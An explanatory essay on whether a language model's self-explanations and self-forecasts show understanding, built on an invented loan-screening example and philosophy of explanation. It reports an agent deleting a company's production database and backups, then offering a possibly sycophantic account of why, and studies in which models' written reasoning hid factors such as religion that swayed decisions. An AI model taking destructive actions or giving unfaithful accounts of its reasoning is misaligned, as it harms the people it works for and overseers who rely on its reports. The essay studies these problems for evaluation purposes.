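# What counts as evidence that a model understands its own behaviour

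## The claim to be judged and the ways a model reports on itself

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. When people ask it about itself, it can give a self-explanation, which is a statement of why it produced a particular output, or a self-forecast, which is a statement of what it would do in a different case, or how often. Researchers disagree about the value of such statements. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that the "explanations" do not reflect the process behind the output. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that leading models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it. Both could be right, since the first claim is about reasons and the second is about predictions. The phrase "the model understands its own behaviour" can refer to either.

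In this invented case, a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant earns £24,000 a year, wants to borrow £15,000, has held the same job for six years and missed a credit-card payment two years ago. The model outputs "Reject". A loan officer types "Why?", and the model responds that the applicant's income is too low.

An officer who concludes that the model understands what it did might mean that it knows why it rejected this application. This decision claim is true only if income made the difference here and the missed payment, say, did not. The officer might instead mean that the model knows how it tends to act, for example that it turns down most people who earn under £25,000 and usually overlooks an old missed payment. The officer could check this tendency claim without settling why the model rejected this particular application. The computation claim requires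 more, namely that the model knows what steps led from the words of the application to the word "Reject", such as whether it compared the loan with the income at all.

In all three, "knows" means only that the model's statement is right, and not by luck. This doesn't require the model to be conscious. Prediction-based and narrative-based accounts disagree about how much more "understanding" requires. On prediction-based accounts, understanding something means being able to say correctly how it would change if conditions changed. On narrative-based accounts, it means grasping the parts together in an account that makes sense of them.

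### What happens when the model answers

The prompt is the text a model receives, which here consists of the bank's instructions and the application. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text.

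*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and different explanations too. Repeated sampling means running the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Suppose the bank runs the invented application a hundred times and gets 70 rejections and 30 approvals. The officer saw only one run, which gave a rejection and a reason, both without qualification. The application was rejected partly because of the random draw, and a model that cites only income leaves this out.

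The probabilities depend on two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit its training examples well, and they then stay the same from one application to the next. The activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from its weights and a particular prompt, so they differ with every application. Fine-tuning is a further round of training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the weights and often the model's behaviour, which makes it harder to train a model to describe itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour and found that the behaviour changed, so a tuned model was partly describing the model as it was before fine-tuning.

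With these terms the difference between tendencies and computation becomes exact. Naphade and colleagues write π(a|s) for a model's policy: the probability that it produces the word *a* after the text *s*. Let *f* stand for some question about the policy, such as "what will the second word of the reply be?" A model has policy introspection for that question if it can compute

f(π(a|s), s)

directly and with high accuracy, without first writing out the reply and reading off the result. Mechanistic introspection allows questions about the weights θ as well:

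f(θ, π(a|s), s)

This includes the activations and the circuits that produce them. The tendency claim is about π and the computation claim is about θ. The decision claim doesn't fit neatly into either category, but it is mostly about how π would change if something in *s* were different, for instance if the applicant earned more. Anyone who can run the model enough times can establish facts about π, but establishing facts about θ requires access to the model's internals.

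Real models have got one of these right without the others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had fine-tuned on examples of insecure code, and which could then state "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to say so. The statement correctly describes a tendency, but it doesn't explain the flaw in any one program or describe the computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points to failures in the other direction, where models do a calculation and then misdescribe the internal mechanism that did it. It also notes that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training included that description, without inspecting its own architecture, so the statement is not evidence that the model understands itself.

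### Four kinds of report

The officer's "Why?" is only one way to get a model to report on itself. The table lists the usual ways, using the invented loan as the example.

| Form of report | In the loan case | Claim it bears on | What a judge can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to "why?" | "The income is too low." | Decision | Whether the answer changes when the income does |
| Written reasoning before the answer | A paragraph that weighs income and debts, then "Reject" | Decision | The same, and whether anything missing from the paragraph also moves the answer |
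| Self-forecast | "I would reject about 80% of applications like this." | Tendency | The rate over many runs and many applications |
| Answer to "would this edit change your answer?" | "At £35,000 I would approve." | Decision, and tendencies close to this case | The answer to the edited application |

No row of the table includes the computation claim. A model can write that it divided one number by another, and that may be true, but checking it requires looking at the model's activations.

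"Why?" is also the least specific of the questions. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, starts from the idea that an explanation answers a why-question and shows how much such a question leaves open. "Why did this person get this prediction?" in principle covers the entire history behind the output. "Why this prediction rather than the other one?" is narrower. "Which inputs close to this one would get the other prediction?" is narrower still, and though it is hardly a why-question, it has an answer we can check. "Income" might be a good answer to one of these questions and a bad answer to another. If either an income of £35,000 or a clean payment record would have led to approval, "income" is a true but incomplete answer to the last question, because it leaves out the payment record.

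When the officer asks the question, the application and the word "Reject" are already in the text, and the model writes its explanation the same way it writes anything else. A different model could read the same exchange and write the same sentence about income. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore proposes calling a self-report introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. An account of one's own behaviour that sounds sincere but does not come from the behaviour's real causes is a confabulation.

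In the transformer, the design behind most current models, the computation for later words can draw on intermediate results from earlier ones. The architecture therefore does not rule out a causal link between the process that produced an answer and the model's explanation of it. Herrewijnen and colleagues' stronger claim, that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs because explanation and prediction come from the same process, seems too quick. The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* produced some accurate reports on internal states, though unreliably. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that the wording of the reply does not show whether there was a link, which is enough to worry the officer.

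Written reasoning, or chain of thought, comes before the answer and becomes part of the text from which the model computes it. It can therefore influence the decision, unlike an explanation given afterwards, but it can also omit factors that influenced it. Asking for reasons also changes the prompt, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that this can alter how accurately a model predicts. If a bank tests its model with explanations switched on and then runs it with them off, it may have collected reasons for decisions that the working system does not make.

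Self-forecasts are easier to score, provided that they contain a number. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort self-descriptions by their object (internal mechanisms, behaviours, uncertainty, weights) and by whether they contrast two inputs, as in "I would refuse this but not that", or state a general property, as in "I am helpful". A general property is hard to pin down. "I am a cautious lender" fits a rejection rate of 40% as well as one of 90%. For numerical statements Pres and colleagues give a scheme, meant for a model's confidence that it will answer correctly, which carries over to loans. Let *q* be the stated probability of rejection, and let *aᵢ* be 1 if run *i* ends in a rejection and 0 if it does not. After *N* runs the judge compares *q* with

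(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

The model rejected the invented application in 70 of 100 runs, so the right forecast would be 0.7 rather than 1. Forecasts can be badly wrong. Blandfort and Pawar measured, among other behaviours, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. They measured this rate separately for each school or university subject in a standard test, and Llama-3.3-70B forecast that its own rate would be 0% in every subject.

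### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people conflate when they call an explanation good. An explanation is plausible if it convinces human readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. The paper's example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, generates the explanation. The explanation will read well, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the first component made the decision.

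In the invented loan case, "the income is too low" is a plausible reason for rejection, but it could still be unfaithful. It would be unfaithful if the model kept rejecting the application after the bank raised the income to £60,000, but approved it once the bank restored the original income and deleted the missed payment. An implausible explanation can also be faithful. If the model had answered "because the covering letter is too chatty", the officer would have assumed it was malfunctioning, but the answer would have been faithful if the letter's tone had caused the rejection.

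A model's written reasoning can leave out a factor that affects its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, presented in pairs of versions that differed in one respect. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved the formally worded version 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, but their written reasoning seldom mentioned tone. In another pair, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and rejected the other, although they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning discussed the debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it an insurmountable problem in the rejection and saying that good creditworthiness outweighed it in the approval.

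One such pair proves little, because each version was run only once and answers vary between runs. But across all 2,500 applications, Claude approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, far more than chance would produce, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. So even if debt-to-income was a real factor in every decision, a judge who read only the reasoning would have missed that religion changed some of them.

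Faithfulness is also different from being right about the applicant. A model that rejects someone for a bad reason and reports that reason has explained itself faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would need to know how the model works, and someone who knew that would not need an explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, presumably worse than no explanation. They also want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no, because any explanation short enough to be useful simplifies, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. The degree is still hard to measure.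 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, because they cannot observe the decision process directly.

### The reader's understanding and the model's

Suppose the loan officer reads the model's self-explanations for a month and can then predict nine out of ten of its decisions. The officer now understands the model, at least in the sense of being able to predict it. This doesn't show that the model understands itself, because a colleague who had gone through the bank's records and written "it mostly goes by income" would have taught the officer just as much.

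Many published tests measure how much a model's explanations help a reader predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) show a second model, the predictor, how the model under study (the target) answered one question. The predictor then guesses the target's answer to a similar question, first without the target's explanation and then with it. The score is the improvement in the predictor's guesses. On average the explanations helped, though between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the target, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. This score alone does not show what the target knows about itself, so Mayne and colleagues also compared the target's explanations with ones that other models had written for the same answers.

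Explanations can help users make better decisions even when they have no connection with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users can therefore judge when to rely on the model by whether the highlights look sensible, but they learn nothing about why it answers as it does.

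### Asking where testing is hard

If the bank can rerun its model on edited applications, it hardly needs the model's self-reports, because the officer can learn most of what they want to know from the reruns. People rely on self-reports where reruns are expensive or impossible. Blandfort and Pawar observe that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the situations a working model may meet, and that long tasks, tasks with software tools and tasks with several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure. Developers may turn to the model's self-reports in those settings.

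An accident in April 2026 shows what such an account looks like. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. An agent here is a language model plus a harness, the term *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses for the code that calls the model in a loop and carries out its actions. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider. Staff then confronted the agent in the chat window. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) printed the reply, which included the line "I guessed instead of verifying", and commented that the agent had not hallucinated.

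The company should be able to check easily whether the agent opened the provider's documentation before sending the command, using the harness's logs, and whether its instructions forbade destructive actions. "I guessed" is harder to test. It is a decision claim about a single event, so someone would have to rebuild the system as it stood, with the same credentials and the same half-finished task, and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. The reply also came after staff had raised the violation with the agent. Models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, so we would expect roughly this admission whether or not guessing was the cause.

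## Understanding as knowing what would have happened otherwise

The prediction-based account grew out of a theory of scientific explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury briefly drops and then rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that someone has put it in hot water. The laws are that glass conducts heat poorly, and that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury much more. The glass warms first and makes room for the mercury, which therefore drops. Then the mercury warms and climbs. With *C* for the conditions, *L* for the laws and *E* for the sentence that describes the event, the explanation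 has the form

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ and L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ; therefore E

*E* must follow logically, the deduction must need the laws, and the sentences it starts from must be testable and true.

The same deduction is a prediction if someone makes it before the event and an explanation if they make it afterwards. Hempel and Oppenheim call this difference pragmatic and conclude that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it beforehand to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" fails this standard because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. "The income is too low" also fails unless the model can add what it does with low incomes in general.

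### Predictions that explain nothing

Hempel's papers and the reaction to them very strongly shaped the later debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. Much of the reaction consisted of counterexamples. In one, a barometer's reading falls sharply, and we deduce that a storm is coming from the law that storms follow such falls. The deduction has the right form and the prediction is good, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because low air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm.

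Another counterexample concerns a flagpole. When the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height helps to explain the length of the shadow. But the deduction also works backwards:

height = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun)

We can calculate the height of the pole from its shadow, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because of the shadow.

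A language model's self-forecasts can be like the barometer, accurate without identifying the cause. Suppose the bank's model rejects 60% of applicants from one postcode and 30% of applicants from elsewhere, only because incomes in that postcode are lower. If the model outputs "I reject most people from that postcode", it describes its tendency correctly, but an officer who took the postcode as the reason for a rejection would be wrong.

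The random draw causes a separate problem. Hempel later allowed explanations to use statistical laws, but only if they made the event highly probable. The invented application leads to rejection in 70 runs out of 100, so on this view an approval could have no explanation, and a rejection would hardly have one either. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in the 1960s that high probability is the wrong requirement. Nearly everyone recovers from a cold within a week, with or without vitamin C, so taking the vitamin doesn't explain a recovery, however probable the recovery was. Untreated syphilis does explain a case of paresis, a form of paralysis, because people who have it are considerably more likely than others to develop paresis, even though most of them may never do so. For Salmon, the fact we cite has to make a difference to the probability. If the bank's model rejects 70% of typed applications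 and 70% of handwritten ones, the fact that an application was typed doesn't explain its rejection.

### Interventions

Salmon noted that we need controlled experiments to find out whether a treatment makes a difference. James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines explanation in terms of such experiments. As Siegel summarises it in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, X explains Y when intervening on X would predictably produce, prevent or alter Y. An intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route. An explanation therefore answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

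This deals with both counterexamples. If we push the barometer's needle down by hand, no storm follows. Building a wall across the flagpole's shadow shortens the shadow but not the pole, whereas sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow to 8 metres. The postcode fails the same test. The officer could take 500 applications from elsewhere and change only the postcode, to the suspect one. If the model still rejected about 30% of them, the postcode would have had no effect.

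Editing an application can change more than the officer intends. Raising the applicant's income from £24,000 to £35,000 also lowers the loan-to-income ratio from 0.63 to 0.43. To find out whether the model responds to the income or the ratio, the officer could also raise the loan from £15,000 to £21,875, which keeps the ratio at 0.63.

Some explanations also hold over a wider range of interventions than others. Siegel reports that Hitchcock and Woodward call this range invariance and treat it as a measure of an explanation's depth. "I reject incomes under £25,000" might be true only for loans of around £15,000, while "I reject when the loan is more than half the income" might hold for loans of any size. The second explanation would then be deeper, even if both were right about this applicant.

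### From explanation to understanding

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski extend Woodward's theory of explanation to understanding. On their view, to understand something is to be able to make correct what-if inferences about it, and the "number and precision" of those inferences determine how much one understands. Siegel accepts Woodward's theory but rejects the extension because he thinks a correct explanation can fail to produce understanding.

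Understanding is therefore an ability that comes in degrees. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski point out that we judge whether other people understand something by whether they draw the right conclusions about it, not by trying to look into their minds. They would measure what a scientific model adds to our understanding by comparing how many correct inferences we can make with and without it, which is also the idea behind simulatability scores in AI research. They also value some inferences more than others, as the bank would value an inference about income over one about the font.

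Asking what would have happened otherwise helps separate understanding from the feeling of having understood. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood various devices. The participants then explained in detail how the devices worked, answered diagnostic questions and read an expert's explanation, rating their original understanding again after each step. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. If people's confidence is such a poor guide to their understanding, a model's confident tone when explaining itself shouldn't count for much either.

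Verreault-Julien objects in *Understanding With Models* that a merely predictive model can also answer what-if questions, in a sense. For example, "If the barometer had fallen, there would have been a storm" sounds like a correct answer. Verreault-Julien suggests counting only what-if inferences of Woodward's kind as explanatory. For the bank, that means asking the model what would follow from an edit, not just what usually happens to a certain kind of applicant.

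### The questions a model should get right

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez recommends applying Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's notion of understanding to AI systems, but there a person understands the system. Here the model has to understand itself. The officer asks the model each what-if question, then makes that change to the application and runs the new version a hundred times. The counts in this table are invented.

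| Change to the application | Rejections in 100 runs | What the model should be able to say |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | It usually rejects this application, but not always |
| Income of £35,000 | 20 | It would usually approve |
| Missed payment deleted | 66 | This makes little or no difference at the present income |
| Income of £35,000 and missed payment deleted | 4 | The payment record matters once the income is higher |
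| Loan of £8,000 | 15 | A smaller loan would help about as much as a higher income |
| Covering letter in a more formal style | 70 | This makes no difference |

The missed payment shows why single edits are not enough. Deleting it lowers the count from 70 to 66, a gap that chance often produces between two sets of a hundred runs. At the higher income, deleting it lowers the count from 20 to 4, which is very unlikely to be chance. So "The missed payment didn't matter" is a fair answer about this applicant, but it describes the model badly in general. The row about the letter also matters, because a model that understands its decisions should know what doesn't affect them.

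The officer can turn precision into a number. Let *qⱼ* be the rejection rate that the model forecasts for edit *j*, and *rⱼ* the rate in the runs. Over *K* edits, the average error is

(|q₁ − r₁| + |q₂ − r₂| + … + |q_K − r_K|) / K

A model that ignored the edits and answered "70%" every time would be off by 35 percentage points on average over the five edits. A model that answered 20, 70, 20, 15 and 70 would be off by only 4. That is a very good score, but this model has missed that the payment record can matter. The average doesn't show this, so the officer also needs to read the separate answers.

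### A memorised table

Suppose the bank wants its model to do well on such questions. It runs thousands of edited applications through the model and trains it on the results until it has, in effect, memorised a table of questions and answers. The model would then answer every question in the table correctly, but it is hard to believe it would understand its decisions any better.

One reply comes from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who say that understanding is a matter of being able to use knowledge, not only of memorising true statements. Hempel makes a related point, in a passage Páez quotes, that a statement that only sums up a finite list of cases is not a law and lacks a law's power to explain. The table would also have to be very large. Take incomes from £10,000 to £100,000 and loans from £1,000 to £50,000, both in steps of £1,000, with 0 to 40 years in the job and 0 to 5 missed payments.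 These four entries alone allow 1,119,300 different applications, and covering letters would add more. Any real table will have gaps, and the officer can ask about those. The training might also change how the model decides, as fine-tuning did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, and parts of the table would then be out of date.

Ylikoski's view seems to imply that a model with a complete table understands, because he writes that the ability can rest on various foundations as long as the performance is correct. Verreault-Julien thinks that this kind of view puts too much weight on performance and too little on the ability behind it. That seems right about the concept of understanding, but it makes little difference to the bank, because nobody can write a complete table for applications that contain free text.

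### Running the case silently

A model asked "Would you have approved at £35,000?" might process the edited application internally, much as it would in a real run, and report the result. Naphade and colleagues' definition of policy introspection allows this, since it excludes only writing out the reply first. The model's forecasts could then be perfect even if it had no representation of any reason for the decision.

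Roush (2016), in *Simulation and Understanding Other Minds*, discusses a similar case. Someone who consults another person's computer simulation may know which path a storm will take. If they have no sense of how the simulation reached its result, they don't understand why the storm takes that path. Even so, their belief responds to the right things. Let *p* be the statement that the model rejects an application, *b(p)* the forecast that it will, and *q* the statement that the income is under £25,000. Roush speaks of a relevance match when

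P(b(p) | q) / P(b(p) | not q) ≈ P(p | q) / P(p | not q)

If a low income makes rejection three times as likely, it should also make a forecast of rejection about three times as likely. Anyone who reads the output of a good simulation can achieve this match, so Roush also requires the person to own the working model, by having internal states that depend on one another in the way the facts do. These states don't have to be beliefs, and the person may be unable to put them into words. For example, someone can understand a machine through long practice in using it.

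A language model that ran the case silently would seem to meet Roush's condition, because the working model is its own machinery. The best reply to the objection is therefore that silent running is one way of understanding. This doesn't show that every language model understands itself, because the condition also requires the forecast to depend on the machinery that makes the model's decisions. Every language model contains that machinery, but a confabulated forecast doesn't depend on it.

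The reply still leaves the officer without a reason for the rejection. Ylikoski allows for tacit understanding, which lets someone predict or control a thing without being able to state the principles behind it, but says that science requires more. A model with only tacit understanding could predict the effect of every edit correctly and still give a false answer to "Why?". Questions that the model can't answer from a single silent run would expose this. Examples are "What is the lowest income at which you would usually approve?" and "Does the payment record matter more at some incomes than at others?" To answer them, the model would have to compare many runs or already have the pattern.

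Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat a scientist and a computer simulation as a single system that understands, so they might say the same of an agent with a tool for sending edited applications to a copy of itself. But a loan officer with the same tool would do just as well. They also distinguish using a simulation from understanding how it works, since someone who only uses it can't say what would happen if part of it were changed, or which cases it suits. A judge interested in the model's own understanding should turn such tools off.

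None of these questions bears on the computation claim. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a purely functional understanding of AI systems falls short of what explainable AI is meant to provide. Defenders of the prediction-based account can answer that what-if questions also apply to the inside of a model, such as what it would have output if researchers had suppressed the activations that represent income. But they would have to ask those questions separately, because editing the application won't answer them.

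### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

A high score can also come from asking about the wrong applicants. Suppose the officer asks 1,000 what-if questions, 950 about people with salaries and 50 about the self-employed. The model gets 931 of the first group right and 20 of the second. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 40% for the self-employed.

Salmon's discussion of statistical explanation shows why you can't predict this from the 95%. Most streptococcus infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so a patient who takes it will probably recover soon. But a quick recovery is improbable if the patient has a resistant strain, even though it is still true that most infections clear up quickly. In general, the probability of *G* given *F* can be as close to 1 as you like while the probability of *G* given both *F* and *H* is close to 0.

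The account can accommodate this because understanding comes in degrees. In Ylikoski's example, one person may know a personal computer's software and another its hardware, and we can always ask which part someone has understood. Likewise, the bank's model understands how it treats salaried applicants but has little understanding of how it treats the self-employed. This description is fair, but it comes too late for an officer who has to decide whether to believe the model about the next unusual applicant. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are more useful here, because they count the ability to adapt a scientific model to novel situations as part of understanding it. Similarly, a judge can ask the bank's model where its forecasts stop being reliable, and then check the answer.

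### What a test would need

Someone who had no part in training the model should write the questions after training has ended. The model should answer before anyone runs the edited applications, and it should not have the tools to run them itself. Some edits should change two things at once, and some should change things that ought not to matter.

Changing the numbers in familiar applications isn't enough to make the cases new. If the model's training included questions about its treatment of salaried applicants, the test should include a retired applicant who lives on savings, or one whose income is in euros. The judge should report the results for each kind of applicant separately, next to the score a model would get by always forecasting no change. The report can also include forecasts about unedited applications, but a model could get those right from the postcode alone.

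## Understanding as having an account that makes sense of the behaviour

On the narrative-based view, a model lacks understanding if it correctly predicts the effect of every edit but can't give a rejected applicant a sensible explanation. Philosophers developed this idea for history and fiction, and later extended it to science and people's reasons for acting. They disagree about whether an account that makes sense of something must also get its causes right. This disagreement matters here because language models can very easily write accounts that make sense.

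### Grasping events together

The philosopher of history Louis Mink was dissatisfied with the idea that historians make events intelligible by revealing their causes. According to Velleman's *Narrative Explanation* (2003), Mink took comprehension literally, as a "grasping together". We learn the events of a story one after another, but once we know the outcome we can think of them all at once, each in relation to it. In *Treasure Island*, every major event prompts, helps or hinders the hunt for Flint's treasure. The hindrances don't explain why the heroes found the treasure, but a reader who missed them would not have followed the story.

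In the invented loan case, a list of what caused the rejection would leave out the applicant's six years in the same job, which presumably counted in their favour. Mink's kind of account would include those years as a point that the low income outweighed.

Other philosophers think that a narrative gives us understanding only through the causes it describes. The novelist E. M. Forster wrote that "the king died and then the queen died" becomes a plot when we add "of grief", and the philosopher Noël Carroll argues that events form a narrative only if earlier ones helped to cause later ones. If Carroll is right, we could move the causal information from a story into a table and lose no understanding. The narrative-based account would then add nothing to the prediction-based one. Velleman therefore looks for a good story without a causal link.

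### The statue of Mitys

He finds one in Aristotle. A man murdered Mitys of Argos, and later a statue of Mitys fell on the murderer and killed him. Velleman thinks this is a good story even if the statue fell by accident. In one of Carroll's examples, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Copernicus independently discovered the same thing many centuries later. These two events have no causal link either, but they hardly make a story.

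Velleman attributes the difference to the audience's feelings. The murder makes us indignant and the murderer's death satisfies that indignation, whereas Copernicus's discovery resolves no feeling that Aristarchus's aroused. Some emotions, such as fear, can start a sequence of emotions but can't end it, because they push people to act and so give way to other emotions, while grief can end one. The last emotion also incorporates the earlier ones, since grief at a tragic ending is partly grief for the hopes that came before. The audience finishes with a settled attitude to the whole series of events, and for Velleman this is the understanding that stories as such provide. We can understand what the events mean to us in this way without knowing how they came about.

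Velleman warns that audiences mistake "emotional closure for intellectual closure". Once they have sorted out their feelings about the events, they believe they have sorted out the events. This mistake is made worse by our tendency to believe whichever of two conflicting accounts explains more, which is rational only if the account explains how things came about rather than just settling our feelings. In the story of Mitys, a statue kills its subject's murderer. That is so unlikely that we ought to doubt the story, but Velleman suspects that most of us think "of course" instead. He therefore advises philosophers of law to think twice before celebrating storytelling in court.

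The PocketOS agent's admission that it "guessed instead of verifying" deserves the same suspicion, because a confession can be a satisfying end to the story even if it is inaccurate. *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are* (Farrell, 2024) treats a narrative explanation as a hypothesis and proposes checking whether the events happened, whether each caused the next, and how much they changed the likelihood of the outcome. PocketOS would therefore have to show that opening the documentation would have prevented the deletion.

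### A defence of stories

Defenders of narrative often reply that stories convey something other than causes, such as what an event means or what it is like to live through it. *Narrative Understanding* (Prescott-Couch, 2024) rejects this reply because a writer who knows what eviction means for a family can state it and argue for it directly, and a reader of a complex story usually knows too much to share a character's experience.

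Prescott-Couch's own defence of stories is that they can teach skills. A phone book sorted by number contains the same information as one sorted by name, but only the first makes it easy to look up who called. Similarly, a story can arrange causal information so that people can use it. Matthew Desmond's *Evicted* follows landlords and tenants in Milwaukee, and a reader who has imagined those tenants' lives may be quicker to infer how a new eviction policy would affect their children's schooling. Stories can also teach readers to respond with fitting feelings, such as concern for the tenants, which Prescott-Couch counts as part of understanding people.

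This is a good defence of *Evicted*, but Desmond also used statistics to estimate the effects of eviction, and the defence gives us no reason to believe a story without such support. The defence is also about the reader's skills. A self-explanation written as a story might help the loan officer reason about the bank's model, but this would not show that the model understood itself.

### Lewis's letter of recommendation

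Siegel combines the two accounts. On his view, an explanation gives someone understanding of an outcome if it meets two conditions:

- it is correct by Woodward's standard, so that intervening on the cause it names would change the outcome;
- the person grasps how its parts bear on the outcome, in the way that we grasp how the events of a story lead to its ending.

Someone who has the grasp without a correct explanation has only a sense of understanding. To show that a correct explanation isn't enough either, Siegel borrows a case from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for a job candidate, who would not have got the job without it. The candidate meets a partner there, and they have children and grandchildren. Siegel compares four descriptions of these events, each given to a reader who knows nothing else about the people. The descriptions are shortened here.

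| Version | Description |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Lewis's letter caused the candidate's grandchildren to exist. |
| Linked story | The letter got the candidate a job at Cornell. The candidate met their partner while teaching there. They had children, who had children. |
| Hiring details | The letter caused the grandchildren to exist. Lewis wrote it because the dissertation impressed him. It went to Cornell by post. A member of the hiring committee admired Lewis's work. |
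| Unlinked events | The letter got the candidate a teaching job. The candidate met Y in 1991. A and B were born. The candidate's grandchildren were born. |

All four are true, and all count as explanations by Woodward's standard, since there would have been no grandchildren without the letter. But only the linked story seems satisfactory, and Siegel asks why.

Siegel concludes that the linked story is better because it lets us grasp how the letter led to the grandchildren. The difference can't be the amount of causal information, he argues, because the hiring details answer as many what-if questions as the linked story. For example, if someone had stolen the letter from the mail truck and shredded it, the grandchildren would not exist. Lewis and Woodward blamed the bare claim's oddness on the fragility of the connection, which a small change in circumstances would have broken, but the linked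 story describes the same fragile chain of events. The range of interventions over which the connection holds is also the same in every version, because it depends on the events and not on how they are described.

The argument shows that counting what-if questions is not enough. I doubt it shows that understanding involves more than what-if inference, because the four versions don't support the same inferences. We can infer from the linked story that the candidate would probably not have met this partner if they had turned down Cornell. The unlinked events don't allow this inference, since they omit where the candidate met Y and even that Y was the partner. The hiring details are all about the first step. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who value some inferences more than others, could therefore prefer the linked story without adding to their theory.

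Siegel's better example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT. Someone who knows the law can calculate that heating a sealed, rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%. They may still have no idea how heat does this until they learn that the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder. A defender of the prediction-based account could answer that knowing about the molecules raises new what-if questions, which seems right. These questions also give the loan officer something to test.

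Suppose the model rejects a different applicant and states that the word "seasonal" in the covering letter caused the rejection. This may be correct and still leave the officer puzzled. If the model adds that it took "seasonal" to mean that the income might stop, the officer can see why the word might matter. This explanation also implies a new prediction, that the word will stop mattering if the applicant encloses a permanent contract. If the word still matters, the explanation made sense of the decision but was false.

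Siegel also cites a way to measure the grasp itself. Ash and colleagues gave people a picture book in which a boy loses his pet frog and later finds it, then scored whether they recognised that it was the same frog. People with certain brain diseases had trouble with this. Someone can correctly describe the final picture as a boy and his dog coming upon a frog, and still miss the point of the story because they don't realise it is the frog he lost. A model might likewise describe the effect of each entry in an application correctly but fail to connect them.

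Siegel limits his view to scientific understanding and leaves open whether it extends to other kinds. His view fits a researcher who studies the bank's model from outside. But when the model gives reasons for its own decision, it speaks as the one that made it, and philosophers have long thought that this changes what a statement of reasons does.

### When the speaker is the one who acted

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two kinds of question that people can ask about their own minds. We answer theoretical questions, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering something, and deliberative questions, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. Many questions about belief are deliberative too. If someone asks whether you think you will get there on time, you think about the traffic rather than examine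 your own mind. In answering this way, you take responsibility for the belief, so your answer is partly a commitment.

In *Knowing Our Reasons*, Keeling (2018) makes a similar case about the reasons for our beliefs and actions. She imagines reaching for sunblock in a supermarket and telling a friend that she believes the weekend will be sunny because the clouds look fine. When the friend mentions that rain is forecast, she withdraws her hand. She knew her reason by considering what supported the belief, without studying her own behaviour. Because the clouds really were her reason, she acted differently once she learned that they were a poor guide.

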